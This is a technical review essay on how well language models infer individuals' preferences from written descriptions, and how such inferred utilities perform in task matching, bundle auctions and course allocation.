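Language models have done poorly in tests that include such a statistical benchmark. Chen (2026), in *When Synthetic Users Fail*, compared four models with simple predictors fitted to other people's survey answers. When the prompt included demographic descriptions, no language model predicted individuals better than the best simple predictor, and all four did much worse on questions about cultural values. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) cites industry tests in which accuracy fell as the target group became narrower. In *Can Large Language Models Simulate Human Responses?* (2025), the best model predicted 77 per cent of people's choices about home heating, which was too low for practical use according to the paper. That figure is hard to judge without a test-retest rate, since 77 per cent would be excellent if people repeated only 74 per cent of their own choices.

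Richer information helps in some settings. *Augmenting Survey Data with Generative AI* (2026) used language models to estimate how much people would need to be paid to give up various digital and traditional goods. Giving the models detailed context beyond demographics significantly improved their predictions, and fine-tuning improved them further, while changing the temperature or prompt style made little difference. Accuracy still varied between goods and demographic groups, so predictions can remain poor for some groups even when they improve on average.

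## Accuracy for one person, from that person's own words

Demographics and general attitudes hardly helped GPT-5.4 predict which life story an individual would choose. A paragraph in which the person describes her own wishes might help more, because she can mention whatever matters to her. Rusak and colleagues tested this with 781 workers on Prolific. The options were the kind of paid tasks that researchers post on the platform, which the workers knew well.

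### From a paragraph to fifty utilities

Each worker first wrote advice for a friend who would pick tasks for them, covering what to look for and what to avoid. The workers then ranked 50 tasks, such as memory exercises, political surveys and product tests, which took 5 to 45 minutes and paid $10 to $20 an hour. Workers earned a bonus if their advice matched their ranking.

The descriptions contain information that the ranking does not. One worker wanted to avoid anything involving animals because an earlier task had included graphic material without a warning. None of the 50 tasks was about animals, so this wish could not affect the ranking, but it would matter if a task involving animals were added.

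A language model used the standard gamble to turn each description into utilities between 0 and 1. The task the worker had ranked first was set at 1, so this anchor came from the ranking rather than the description. The model chose the task that fitted the description worst as the anchor at 0. It assessed the other tasks in batches of six (the printed prompt asks for eight) because it sometimes returned the wrong number of answers for longer lists. Every batch used the same two anchors, which put all the answers on one scale.

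The model therefore had more information than the worker's own words. Someone whose favourite task is a short puzzle probably likes other puzzles too, so the model could use the favourite task as a clue even if the description didn't mention puzzles. The prompt also contained sample answers such as 0.83, 0.81 and 0.78, which may have pulled the model's answers toward those values.

The paper names GPT-4o only for a small example about fruit and doesn't identify the model that produced the utilities. Any model available in April 2025 is now much weaker than the best ones. Manning's résumé lists a paper in progress by the same three authors, *Taste-as-Program*, which is probably a later version. Horton's list of papers doesn't include it, so the 2025 results are still the ones to use.

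### People's rankings as a benchmark

Comparing the ranking implied by the utilities with the worker's own is a limited check, because workers had mostly sorted only their favourites. The average list was about 19 moves from its starting order, compared with 39 for a full sort, and few moves put a task between 20th and 45th place. Roughly 90 per cent of lists were fewer than 34 moves from their starting order, and 34 was the fewest moves that any of 1,000 random orderings needed.

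Higher stakes didn't solve the problem. One of the researchers had teams of MBA students rank 31 companies, and the teams knew the ranking would help decide which company's project they worked on for a semester. They still left their lists partly unsorted, though less so than the Prolific workers.

Rusak and colleagues measured disagreement with the Kendall tau distance, which counts the pairs of items that two rankings put in opposite orders. Suppose a worker ranks a puzzle first, a survey second and an interview third, while the model ranks the interview first, the puzzle second and the survey third. Both rankings put the puzzle above the survey, but the worker's puts the interview below both and the model's puts it above both. The distance is therefore 2 out of a possible 3, even though moving only the interview would make the rankings identical.

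The researchers left out each worker's favourite task because the model had been given it. The other 49 tasks form 49 × 48 / 2 = 1,176 pairs, and a random ordering gets half of them wrong on average, a distance of 588. Even a perfect model would not reach a distance of zero. Suppose a worker moves her 19 favourites to the top in the right order and leaves the other 31 tasks in the random order she found them. Those 31 tasks form 465 pairs, and a model that knew her true preferences would still disagree with her list on about half of them, or roughly 230.

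The actual distances were clearly smaller than those of random orderings, so the utilities contain information about the workers' preferences. But random order is easy to beat, and a model that ignored every description and put short, well-paid tasks first would probably beat it too. A better control would give the model a different worker's description and measure how much closer the worker's own description brings it to that worker's list.

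The distance was also smaller for workers who had made more moves (correlation −0.38) and for those who had spent more time on the ranking (−0.36). Rusak and colleagues plausibly take this as a sign that the comparison understates the model's accuracy, because the model did better against careful rankings, which are a better benchmark.

The same correlation could have other explanations, though. A worker who ranks carefully may also write a clearer description, in which case the model really is less accurate for careless workers. People with simple criteria, such as "as short as possible", may find it easier both to sort 50 tasks and to explain what they want. Comparing workers whose descriptions are equally long and detailed would help separate these explanations from differences in benchmark quality.

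### Two ways to share out the tasks

The researchers also tested whether the utilities were good enough for assigning tasks, with at most one worker per task. They compared two mechanisms that need different information.

In random serial dictatorship, people take turns in a random order to pick from what is left. It needs only their rankings, and nobody can gain by misreporting theirs. Language models seem to behave accordingly, since the agents in *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?* (2026) reported their preferences truthfully almost every time under it.

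The Hylland-Zeckhauser market, from 1979, also uses the strength of preferences. Everyone receives the same amount of artificial money and spends it on chances of getting options. Prices adjust until the chances sold for each option add up to 100 per cent, and a lottery then assigns the options with those chances. People have to choose between lotteries, so the mechanism needs von Neumann-Morgenstern utilities. It would be very tedious for each person to state 50 of these, so a model that can derive them from a paragraph would be useful.

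Take three imaginary workers who all rank a game first, a survey second and an interview last.

| | Game | Survey | Interview | Serial dictatorship | Hylland-Zeckhauser |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ines | 1 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.37 | 0.50 |
| Jonas | 1 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.37 | 0.50 |
| Kofi | 1 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.63 | 0.90 |

The last two columns show expected utilities. Under serial dictatorship, everyone has a one-third chance of each task. In the market, each worker has a budget of 1, and the prices settle at 2 for the game, 1 for the survey and 0 for the interview. Kofi buys the survey outright because he likes it almost as much as the game. Ines and Jonas each buy a one-half chance of the game and do the interview if they don't get it. All three are better off than under serial dictatorship. The gain can be much greater in larger markets. *Cardinal-Utility Matching Markets* (2024) describes a case in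 which everyone's utility rises by a factor that grows with the logarithm of the number of people.

These gains depend on accurate utilities. Suppose a language model mixes up Ines and Kofi, giving her 0.9 for the survey and him 0.1. The market now assigns Ines the survey, which is really worth only 0.1 to her, and leaves Kofi with an even chance of the game or the interview, worth 0.5. Both would have been better off under serial dictatorship, which ignores the strength of their preferences.

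But anyone who evaluated this outcome with the model's own numbers would miss the problem, because the evaluation would be circular: the same numbers produced the allocation. They would credit Ines with 0.9 and Kofi with 0.5, and conclude that the market had made everyone better off.

Rusak and colleagues faced this problem in their simulations. They built two markets of 50 people around each worker, a congested one with the 49 others whose rankings were most similar and an uncongested one with the 49 whose rankings were most different. In measuring similarity, they gave more weight to disagreements near the top of the rankings, because over 90 per cent of matches fall within a person's top 15. Judged by the model's utilities, Hylland-Zeckhauser did much better than serial dictatorship in congested markets. The researchers acknowledge that this test is circular, and they also judged the matches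 by the workers' own rankings. Hylland-Zeckhauser again did better under congestion, giving more people a match near the top of their lists. This second comparison is more convincing, although it relies on rankings that the workers hadn't finished.

### Which task people chose

For a more direct test, the researchers invited all 781 workers back after two days, and 704 returned. Each worker saw up to three tasks, one from each of three mechanisms, and picked the one they preferred without knowing which mechanism had assigned each task. Hylland-Zeckhauser had used the model's utilities, and serial dictatorship had used the workers' own rankings. The third mechanism was a job application game in which each worker had applied for one task, with a random draw if several applied for the same one.

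In uncongested markets, about 45 per cent of workers chose the task from the application game, about 35 per cent chose the one from serial dictatorship, and the fewest chose the one from Hylland-Zeckhauser. In congested markets, the application game's share fell to about 30 per cent and Hylland-Zeckhauser's rose substantially, but serial dictatorship had the largest share.

Participants' choices suggest that matches based on the model's utilities become more attractive when many people want the same tasks. Even then, a mechanism that needed only the workers' incomplete rankings did better. The choices don't support the stronger claim in the paper's abstract, that participants prefer matches based on the model's utilities to simpler alternatives under high congestion.

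The results for the application game are also hard to interpret. Workers who lost the draw got no task from the game and chose between the other two. The game's task was included only for workers who had won it, and they had always picked that task two days earlier. The shares therefore don't reflect the risk of getting nothing, which is the game's main drawback.

The mechanisms also differed in both their rules and their data. If someone got a poor task under Hylland-Zeckhauser, the cause could be an error in the model's utilities or bad luck in the lottery. Running serial dictatorship twice, once with the worker's ranking and once with the model's, would be a much cleaner test of how well the model interpreted the descriptions.

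The follow-up also tested mostly the part of the list that people had sorted well. In uncongested markets, at least one mechanism gave 63 per cent of workers their first choice and 83 per cent a task from their top ten. Even in congested markets, the figures were 26 and 67 per cent. Rusak and colleagues expect the model to help most with acceptable but unexciting tasks in the middle of the list, where people's rankings are weakest. This seems reasonable, but their experiment provides little evidence for or against it.

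### Predicting a person's other choices

A stricter test gives a model one person's description of what they want and checks its predictions against choices by that person that the model hasn't seen. Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran this test with chatbot conversations in *PRISM-X*. In 2023, participants in the PRISM project wrote a description of their values and a few sentences about how they wanted an AI system to behave. Two years later, 530 of them returned, talked with four models side by side and ranked the conversations.

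The researchers then gave GPT-4o each person's demographics and written descriptions and had it rank the four models as that person would. In one version, GPT-4o read the person's actual conversations, and in the other it played the person and held new conversations. The researchers measured agreement with Kendall's tau, which is the share of pairs in the same order minus the share in opposite orders. The table converts tau into the share of pairs in the same order.

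| | Pairs in the right order | Favourite identified |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 50% | 25% |
| GPT-4o, holding its own conversations | 56% | 32.3% |
| GPT-4o, reading the person's conversations | 61% | 40.1% |
| The person's own ratings of the same conversations | 79% | 68.8% |

The last row compares people's rankings with the ratings they gave in the same session, so the figure would probably be lower if they had answered weeks apart. But GPT-4o was far below this ceiling. The odds reported for the rankings imply that the most popular model came first about 33 per cent of the time, so a predictor that always named it would have been right that often. GPT-4o, which read the descriptions and the conversations, did only 7 points better.

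Out-of-date descriptions are unlikely to be the reason, since 92 per cent of participants agreed that what they wrote in 2023 still reflected their preferences. GPT-4o is an old model, and a newer one might do better. As in the life-story study, average preferences were much easier to predict than an individual's. The four models' strengths in GPT-4o's rankings correlated at 0.99 with their strengths in people's rankings. However, four models are very few for a correlation, and GPT-4o put the top two in the wrong order when it read people's conversations.

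In *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) used the original PRISM data to test how well people's statements predict their later ratings. The 1,396 participants in their analysis had rated the importance of qualities such as factuality, creativity and safety, then scored replies from 21 models. A statistical model with no personal information put 65.8 per cent of pairs of replies in the right order. Adding the importance ratings didn't improve accuracy. The most useful personal information, people's written comments on other conversations, raised it by 0.13 percentage points. Switching to a better statistical model, still without personal information, raised it by 1.11 points.

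This result is limited evidence about language models because simple rules extracted the requests from the comments. An independent check suggested that these rules missed around 80 per cent of requests for shorter or longer replies, and a good language model would find many more of them. However, the participants' own ratings from other conversations did not noticeably improve the predictions either. With about six conversations per person, even observed behaviour revealed little about individual tastes. People may also agree more about what makes a good chatbot reply than about flats or paid tasks, which would leave fewer individual differences for a description to explain.

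### General priorities and specific requests

For anyone designing questions, the most useful finding is that reply length had the strongest association with ratings of any feature Chen and colleagues measured, even though the survey had never asked about it. People's relative priorities among the listed qualities didn't predict how much they rewarded longer replies, but those who had asked for shorter replies in earlier conversations gave length less weight later.

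The researchers also found that people who cared more about a quality gave higher ratings to models that other participants considered strong on it. The link disappeared when the researchers measured the quality with a simple feature of the text, such as the count of numbers and names for informativeness. So the stated priorities were genuine, but it was hard to tell which features of a reply would satisfy them. A model reading Leila's message has the same problem, since it has to decide how many minutes on a bike still count as a "short ride".

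*Enhancing Rating Prediction with Off-the-Shelf LLMs Using In-Context User Reviews* (2025) found that language models predicted a user's ratings better from the user's reviews of individual items than from general descriptions of the user's taste. However, a language model wrote those descriptions, and people might describe their own taste better.

General descriptions can still be useful when little else is available. *Text as the Richest Preference Signal* (Cruz, Kleinberg and Abebe, 2026) compared free-text profiles with collaborative filtering, which predicts a person's preferences from those of people with similar histories. The profiles worked much better when the person had little history and remained competitive as it grew. Combining the two gave the best results.

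Longer texts have produced mixed results. *Synthetic Personalities* describes a study that interviewed 1,052 Americans for two hours each and put each person's transcript, about 6,500 words, into a model's prompt. The model scored 0.83 on a general social survey, where 1 means predicting people's answers as well as they repeat them, compared with 0.74 from demographics alone. It scored only 0.66 on economic games, which are closer to the preferences that a market needs. In *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025), accuracy was 0.748 with rich data about each person and 0.746 with demographics only, although the rich data improved the correlation between predicted and actual answers.

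The results may differ because the second study asked about matters further from what the model knew about each person. An interview about someone's life covers many of the attitudes in a social survey, but not necessarily how they would weigh a balcony against a home office. Shortening a long text before giving it to the model may also lose information. *Structuring Survey Histories for LLM Digital Twins* (2026) reports that summarising interviews barely reduced accuracy in one study, while summaries of survey answers did worse than the full answers in another.

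### Filling the gaps with typical tastes

Even a careful description leaves out most of what could matter. Leila doesn't mention noise, parking or which floor she prefers. Some of this may not matter to her, some may seem too obvious to mention, and some may occur to her only when she visits a flat. Park, Donahue and Raghavan point out in *When to Ask a Question* that leaving out details can be rational, because the effort of writing down a weak preference may outweigh the benefit of having it met.

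A model that has to score every flat must still assume something about the missing details, and the most accurate assumption on average is that the person wants what most similar people want. This works well for people with common tastes. Jia (2026), in *When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?*, gave models people's background and past survey answers and had the models predict the same people's later answers. The predictions were best for common response patterns and for questions that most people answered alike, and worst for subjective questions and rare answers.

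For someone with unusual tastes, a model's assumptions about unstated preferences can undo much of the benefit of writing a description. Suppose 80 per cent of renters prefer a top-floor flat and Leila is among the 20 per cent who don't. If she forgets to mention this, the model will score top-floor flats higher, and she may not notice why her recommendations are poor. She would need to know the model's default assumptions to see what to correct.

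### When to ask a question

The alternative to guessing is to ask, which takes up the person's time. Park and colleagues built a simple mathematical model of this trade-off. A user has preferences on *n* features, each of which is either 0 or 1. A share α of users belongs to a group that typically wants 0 on every feature, and the rest belong to a group that typically wants 1. Each individual preference differs from the group's pattern with probability *p*. The system knows α and *p* but not which group the user is in. It asks about *k* features, guesses the others and gets *B* of them wrong, leaving the user with a utility of

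*U* = *n* − *k* − *B*.

A question therefore costs as much as one wrong guess.

Suppose a system plans city trips for visitors, 80 per cent of whom usually prefer museums and 20 per cent cafés. At any given stop, a visitor's preference has a 10 per cent chance of differing from their usual one. If the system can't ask questions, it does best by planning a museum trip for everyone. If it asks about one stop, it should plan the other stops to match the answer.

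| Stops | Questions | Museum type | Café type | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 9.0 | 1.0 | 7.40 |
| 10 | 1 | 7.4 | 7.4 | 7.38 |
| 20 | 0 | 18.0 | 2.0 | 14.80 |
| 20 | 1 | 15.6 | 15.6 | 15.58 |

On a trip with ten stops, the question barely changes average utility, but it raises café lovers' utility from 1.0 to 7.4. Most of that gain is offset by losses for museum lovers, who have to answer the question and are sometimes misclassified because they give an untypical answer. With twenty stops, the same question also raises the average, because one answer informs nineteen guesses. A second question would lower the average slightly.

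A question is useless if no answer would change the plan. If visitors depart from their usual preference 40 per cent of the time, a visitor who prefers a café at one stop is still more likely than not to be someone who usually prefers museums, so the system should plan museums for the other stops. The answer settles only one stop, which the system would have got right 56 per cent of the time without asking, and that gain does not justify the question.

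Park and colleagues conclude that a designer who cares about inequality between users should ask more questions than one who only maximises average utility. Their model is deliberately simple. Real users don't fall into two opposite groups, and a language model has to estimate how common each taste is. The effort of answering another question may be tiny compared with a year in the wrong flat, but too much for choosing a ten-minute survey.

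Experiments with people support asking users about their preferences. In an early version of their work, *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models* (2023), Li, Tamkin and colleagues found that when users' preferences were hard to put into words, having language models interview them worked better than having them write prompts or label examples. *Inference-Time Personalized Alignment with a Few User Preference Queries* (2025) selected images and food-related texts for users after asking them to compare a few options. The improvement seen with simulated users also appeared with real ones.

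A system can also show people its guesses and let them correct the wrong ones. In *From Weights to Words*, Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (2026) tested this with 450 people who chose between actions in moral dilemmas and 449 who chose between films. After a choice, the program displayed its inferences in ordinary language, for instance that the person likes highly emotional films. Participants could remove an inference or change its strength on a scale from "prefer to skip" to "love". These corrections improved predictions of choices the program hadn't seen, and participants preferred the resulting profiles of their tastes.

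In the worker experiment, the model asked the workers no questions, and they wrote their descriptions before they saw the 50 tasks. The Hylland-Zeckhauser market depends heavily on how much people value their second and third choices compared with their favourite, and few people would think to explain that in advance. A model could have asked each worker one question about this, such as whether they would take a fairly good task for certain over an even chance of their favourite or their least favourite.

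## Auctions and course allocation with language-model proxies

Each Prolific worker received at most one task, so a model could value the 50 tasks separately. In many markets, people receive several items, and the value of one can depend on the others. A drawing tablet is worth much more to an illustrator who also gets a stylus, but a second stylus adds almost nothing. Her preferences therefore have to cover bundles, which are all the combinations of items she might receive. Each item is either in a bundle or not, so *n* items form 2^*n* bundles. Six items form 64 bundles and 20 form 1,048,576. At ten seconds per bundle, valuing every bundle of the 20 items would take four months of nonstop work.

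*Portfolio Preference Elicitation in Institutional Crossing Markets* (2026) notes that designers usually respond by restricting what people can report. Course Match, which the Wharton and Columbia business schools use, asks students for a value from 0 to 100 for each course and an adjustment for any pair of courses worth more or less together than separately. *Machine Learning-Powered Course Allocation* (Soumalias, Zamanlooy and colleagues, 2022) describes how students coped with this form in a laboratory experiment by Eric Budish and Judd Kessler. On average, students entered values for only half of the 25 courses and made 1.08 of the 300 possible adjustments, and the median student made none. About 16 per cent would have preferred a different schedule to the one they got.

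Ordinary language can be much more concise. The statement "I want Fridays free" gives information about thousands of schedules at once. In early 2025, two research groups tested whether language-model proxies could use such statements to allocate bundles, one in auctions and the other in course allocation. Both used simulated people.

### Allocative efficiency

Allocative efficiency is the total value that people place on what they receive, divided by the highest total that any allocation could achieve. Suppose two bidders, Mira and Theo, want a tablet and a stylus.

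| | Tablet | Stylus | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mira | $150 | $10 | $400 |
| Theo | $200 | $50 | $250 |

The best allocation gives both items to Mira, for a total value of $400. An auctioneer who knew only the single-item values might add them up, value the pair at $160 for Mira and $250 for Theo, and give both items to Theo. Efficiency would be 250/400, or 62.5 per cent. Prices don't affect this figure, because they only move money between the bidders and the seller.

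### Learning a bid from exact questions

Huang, Lock and colleagues (2025), in *Accelerated Preference Elicitation with LLM-Based Proxies*, put a proxy between each bidder and the auctioneer. The proxy keeps an XOR bid, which is a list of bundles with a value for each. The value of any bundle *b* is that of the best listed bundle inside it:

*v*(*b*) = max { *v*(*b*′) : *b*′ is on the list and *b* contains *b*′ }.

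If Mira's list contains the tablet at $150 and the pair at $400, the pair plus some headphones also counts as $400.

In each round of the auction, the auctioneer collects the bids, finds the allocation with the highest total bid and sets each bidder's price for a bundle equal to her own bid for it. Each proxy then finds out whether its bidder is happy with her bundle at that price or would rather have another. If everyone is happy, the auction ends. Otherwise, the proxies of the unhappy bidders update their bids and a new round begins.

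For comparison, Huang and colleagues used a proxy without a language model, based on a 2004 method by Sébastien Lahaie and David Parkes. The method borrows from proper learning, in which a learner's guess always has the same form as what it is learning, here an XOR bid. Mira's list starts empty, so every bundle is free, and she says she would rather have the tablet, stylus and headphones than nothing. The proxy asks what all three are worth to her, and she says $400. The tablet and stylus alone are still worth $400, so the proxy drops the headphones. Without the tablet the value falls to $10, and without the stylus to $150, so both stay. The proxy adds "tablet and stylus, $400" to her list.

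That took five questions for one entry. The method eventually learns every value exactly, and if utility is quasi-linear, the auction ends with the most efficient allocation. But in an auction of six items, a list of ten bundles can require around 60 questions about values.

### Letting a model fill in the gaps

Huang and colleagues added a language model in stages and measured how many interactions with each bidder the auction needed to reach 75 per cent efficiency.

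| Proxy | Interactions |
|---|---|
| Exact questions by a fixed procedure | 10 |
| A model chooses the exact questions | About 10 |
| The model also infers the missing values | 4 |
| The model also starts with an open question | 2 |

The savings came from letting the model estimate values for bundles the bidder hadn't valued, and from first asking a question such as which types of electronics interested her. Using a model to choose the questions produced no savings.

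This is the basis for the claim that the best proxy reached "approximately efficient" outcomes with five times fewer queries. Judging whether 75 per cent is approximately efficient requires knowing what a random allocation would achieve in the simulated auctions. Mira and Theo's two items, for example, can be allocated in four ways, worth $400, $250, $210 and $200, so a random allocation would average 66 per cent of the maximum.

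The proxy also multiplied each inferred value by 0.75 to avoid bidding too much. This makes sense because the auction corrects low bids more easily than high ones. If the proxy bids $300 for a pair worth $400 to Mira and she doesn't get it, she will say she would take it at $300, and the proxy can ask for its exact value. If the proxy bids $500, the price is also $500, so Mira won't ask for the pair. She may discover the error only if she wins and overpays.

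A hybrid proxy relies on the model for ten rounds, then switches to the fixed procedure and shrinks the inferred values by 5 per cent per round, so that after 14 such rounds they have less than half their original weight. The hybrid's estimates were better than the fixed procedure's for about the first 50 interactions, and its auctions ended with the most efficient allocation. However, the fixed procedure learned a bidder's exact values about ten interactions sooner, because the model sometimes wasted questions.

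### Bidders with known values

The experiment used nine groups of three simulated bidders. Each group competed for six items, which were either electronics, jams and chutneys, or scooters and bikes. GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, played both the bidders and the proxies. It first wrote a description of each bidder that included some dollar values, then used the description to value all 64 bundles. The researchers treated these numbers as the bidder's true values so they could calculate efficiency.

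One bidder, Cecilia, is a digital artist who wants an Apple Pencil Pro. According to her description, it is worth $120 to her because similar tools cost about that much in shops, and an iPad Air is worth $600. A proxy that ignored her description and used retail prices could therefore estimate many of her values well. Real bidders' values can differ from market prices in ways that a proxy could learn only from what the bidders say.

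Cecilia's "true" values also contain mistakes. The model valued an iPad Air with an older Apple Pencil by pricing the pencil at $80 instead of $120 because it wasn't the Pro. It then took 10 per cent off the whole bundle for the same reason, which gave $612. A proxy that avoided this double discount would count as less accurate. Huang and colleagues found that Gemini 1.5 Flash derived broadly similar values from the same descriptions. This shows the descriptions are explicit enough for two models to derive similar values, but people may not describe themselves so explicitly.

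The simulated bidders answered exact questions from a stored table, so they never contradicted themselves. A real Mira might say $400 for all three items and $395 without the headphones. The fixed procedure would then count the headphones as needed, because it drops an item only if the value stays exactly the same. Inconsistent answers from people could therefore hurt both the fixed procedure and the language model, and the experiment can't show which they would hurt more. A newer model might not infer consistent values either, since all six models Ford and colleagues audited gave conflicting dollar amounts.

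The experiment also assumed that bidders answer honestly. But bidders pay the full amount of their bids, so someone who reports her true values gains nothing by winning and has a clear reason to understate them. Huang and colleagues leave strategic answers to future research.

Other studies use simulated bidders to test auction rules. Shah, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Learning from synthetic labs*, found that language models that reason before bidding behave much like people in experiments with several classic auction formats. *Engineering Simplicity* (2026) tells each model its exact value for the item, a number from 0 to 49, and varies how the prompt explains the auction. These experiments can show whether a rule confuses bidders, but they provide little evidence about proxies, because the bidders already know their exact values, which a proxy would have to infer from a person's stated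 interests.

### Choosing courses from one written statement

*LLM-Powered Preference Elicitation in Combinatorial Assignment* (Soumalias, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) describes the second system, which extends the 2022 mechanism for course allocation. In the older version, a student fills in the Course Match form and a neural network learns her values from it. She then repeatedly chooses between two schedules, and the program retrains the network on her choices. In simulations based on the mistakes students made in the laboratory, ten of these choices raised students' average utility by 7 to 11 per cent.

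The newer system still starts with the form, but the student also writes one statement about her preferences, and a language model answers the comparisons for her. The program chooses each comparison using ten networks that started from different random settings. Where the networks disagree, the estimate of her preferences is uncertain. The program picks a network at random and takes the schedule it rates highest, then draws again until it gets a different schedule to compare with the first. This method, called double Thompson sampling, concentrates the comparisons on schedules that could be the best.

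Before choosing between two schedules, the language model lists the courses in both, notes how much the student wants each one, and looks for courses that complement each other or overlap. After about 300 comparisons, the student gets the schedule that her trained networks rate highest.

The schedules were worth 19.3 per cent more to the simulated students than those based on the form alone, with a confidence interval of 6.5 points either way. Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, both wrote the statements and answered the comparisons. When ChatGPT did one or both jobs, the gains were 21 to 22 per cent. In the same simulation, the older mechanism gave a gain of 14.2 per cent when students answered 20 comparisons themselves.

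These gains cannot be compared with the 75 per cent efficiency in the auctions, because they measure improvement over the form rather than a share of the best possible result. The researchers also gave every course unlimited seats, so the experiment tests how well the system learns one student's preferences but not how well it would allocate scarce seats. Of the simulated students, 26 per cent got a worse schedule than the form alone would have given them.

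### A loss function that tolerates wrong answers

The proxy answered about 72 per cent of the comparisons correctly, so more than a quarter of the networks' training answers were wrong. Training adjusts a network to reduce a loss function, which measures how far the network's prediction is from the answer it receives. Here, the network uses the Bradley-Terry formula to predict the probability *p* of the proxy's answer.

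The usual loss for such predictions is cross-entropy, −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the network gave to the reported answer. This loss grows without limit as *p* approaches zero, so if a network is nearly certain that a student prefers schedule A and the answer is B, training corrects the network strongly. A strong correction is sensible when the student answered carefully, but risky when the proxy may have misread her statement.

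The newer system instead uses a loss from Zhang and Sabuncu (2018), in *Generalized Cross Entropy Loss for Training Deep Neural Networks with Noisy Labels*:

*L* = (1 − *p*^*q*) / *q*.

As *q* approaches 0, this loss becomes cross-entropy. At *q* = 1 it is 1 − *p*, which is equivalent to the mean absolute error. Soumalias, Jiang and colleagues chose *q* = 0.3 after trying many values. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the gradient of the loss for one answer, with respect to the predicted difference in value between the two schedules, has magnitude *p*^*q*(1 − *p*).

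| Probability the network gave the answer | Pull with cross-entropy | With *q* = 0.3 | With *q* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.41 | 0.25 |
| 10% | 0.90 | 0.45 | 0.09 |
| 1% | 0.99 | 0.25 | 0.01 |

With cross-entropy, the answers the network considered least likely have the most influence. With *q* = 0.3, an answer the network gave a 1 per cent chance has only a quarter as much influence as under cross-entropy. With *q* = 1, it has almost none, so a network that starts out wrong can barely learn from a correct answer. CampusAI's notes on the 2018 paper likewise say that absolute error performs poorly, even though it tolerates wrong answers.

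To test whether the loss function mattered, Soumalias, Jiang and colleagues trained another version of the system with ordinary cross-entropy and gave it the same computing time for tuning. Its gain was 8.3 per cent, less than half the 19.3 per cent with the tolerant loss.

They also offer a proof that a student's true values minimise the tolerant loss whenever the proxy is right more than half the time. The proof requires a symmetric loss, one where the losses for the two possible answers always add up to the same number. This holds for *q* = 1, where the sum is (1 − *p*) + *p* = 1. With *q* = 0.3, the sum is 1.25 when *p* is 50 per cent and 3.33 when *p* is 100 per cent, so the proof doesn't cover the setting the system uses. The proof also assumes that errors are equally likely on every comparison, but a proxy that overlooks one of the student's wishes will be wrong mainly about schedules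 where that wish matters.

A further experiment gives a more realistic estimate of the accuracy required. The researchers replaced the language model with a program that gave wrong answers at random, and ran 1,000 simulations at each accuracy level.

| Accuracy of the answers | Change in the schedule's value |
|---|---|
| 70% | +26.5% |
| 65% | +18.0% |
| 60% | +4.3% |
| 55% | −14.2% |

At 55 per cent, students would have been much better off with the form alone, even though most of the answers were correct.

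The real language model was slightly more accurate than the program, which was right 70 per cent of the time, but its gain was smaller, at 19.3 per cent. This suggests that a model's mistakes reduce the gain more than random ones do, as expected if the model misreads many comparisons in the same way. However, the 19.3 per cent figure is uncertain enough that the difference could be due to chance.

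### What else affected the gain

Without the step-by-step reasoning, the proxy's accuracy fell from 72.3 to 59.6 per cent and the gain fell to a statistically insignificant 3.3 per cent. The reasoning was often poor. In one correct answer, the model listed the same two courses both as complements and as overlapping. In a wrong answer about two almost equally good schedules, it simply chose the one that was ahead in more categories.

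The choice of which schedules to compare may also matter. Double Thompson sampling gave a gain of 19.3 per cent, compared with about 11 per cent for two other selection methods and 9.9 per cent for picking schedules at random. But the confidence intervals overlap, and double Thompson sampling had an advantage because the researchers had tuned the rest of the system with it.

The gain also depended on how badly students filled in the form. When the researchers halved the simulator's settings for mistakes, the gain fell to 3.9 per cent and was no longer statistically significant.

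Shorter statements also reduced the gain, to 10.4 per cent at about 180 words and 6.5 per cent at about 80 words, though the 6.5 per cent gain was not significant. The proxy's accuracy fell only from 72.3 per cent to 71.7 per cent at the middle length and 68.0 per cent at the shortest, so accuracy alone may be a poor guide to the quality of the result. The published example of an 80-word statement ranks the courses but does not include which ones go well together, so a proxy could use it to get many comparisons right and still miss the best combinations.

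The full-length statements were unrealistically thorough. The prompt gave Llama the student's true utilities and told it to cover every group of courses that complement each other or overlap. The simulated student forgets many of her preferences when she fills in the form, then remembers nearly all of them when she writes her statement. A real student who forgets a course on the form may well forget it in her statement too, so part of the measured gain comes from the simulation's design.

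### Testing the systems on people

Human descriptions also vary in ways that the simulations leave out. In *Should I State or Should I Show?*, 296 people completed an experiment that asked them to describe how they choose between lotteries. The researchers excluded six people whose descriptions were completely uninformative and another 23 who had pasted in text. A university has to give every student a schedule, so it can't exclude such students.

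No published study appears to have tested either system with human participants or current models. Newer models would probably answer more comparisons correctly. OpenAI's o1, released in 2024, answered more than 80 per cent correctly in a small trial that Soumalias, Jiang and colleagues stopped because of the cost.

A test with real students is feasible. *Bringing Real Market Participants' Real Preferences into the Lab* (Budish and Kessler) describes a laboratory method that uses students' own preferences instead of artificial ones. Students could fill in the form, write a statement and then choose between the schedules produced from each, without knowing which was which. Researchers would not need to know the students' true utilities. *LLMs for Resource Allocation* (Damle and Faltings, 2025) makes a related comparison for public budgets, between the projects a model funds from inferred preferences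 and those it funds from actual votes.

Such a test should also measure how consistently students answer comparisons. Soumalias, Jiang and colleagues assume that real students are almost always right about which schedule they prefer, and note that the older mechanism loses half its benefit if 16 per cent of students' answers are wrong. People repeated only 74 per cent of their choices between life stories. If schedules are nearly as hard to compare, having students answer the questions themselves would work less well than it did in the simulations.

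### Using guesses to choose questions

The course system relies much more on the model's guesses than the hybrid auction proxy does. In the auction, the guesses affect which allocation the auctioneer proposes and which questions come next, but the bidder's own answers eventually replace them. In the course system, the guesses train the networks that pick the final schedule, and the student can't correct them. Having the model answer the first 290 comparisons and the student answer the last ten, between the schedules that look best by then, might prevent many of the bad results. Nobody seems to have tested this.

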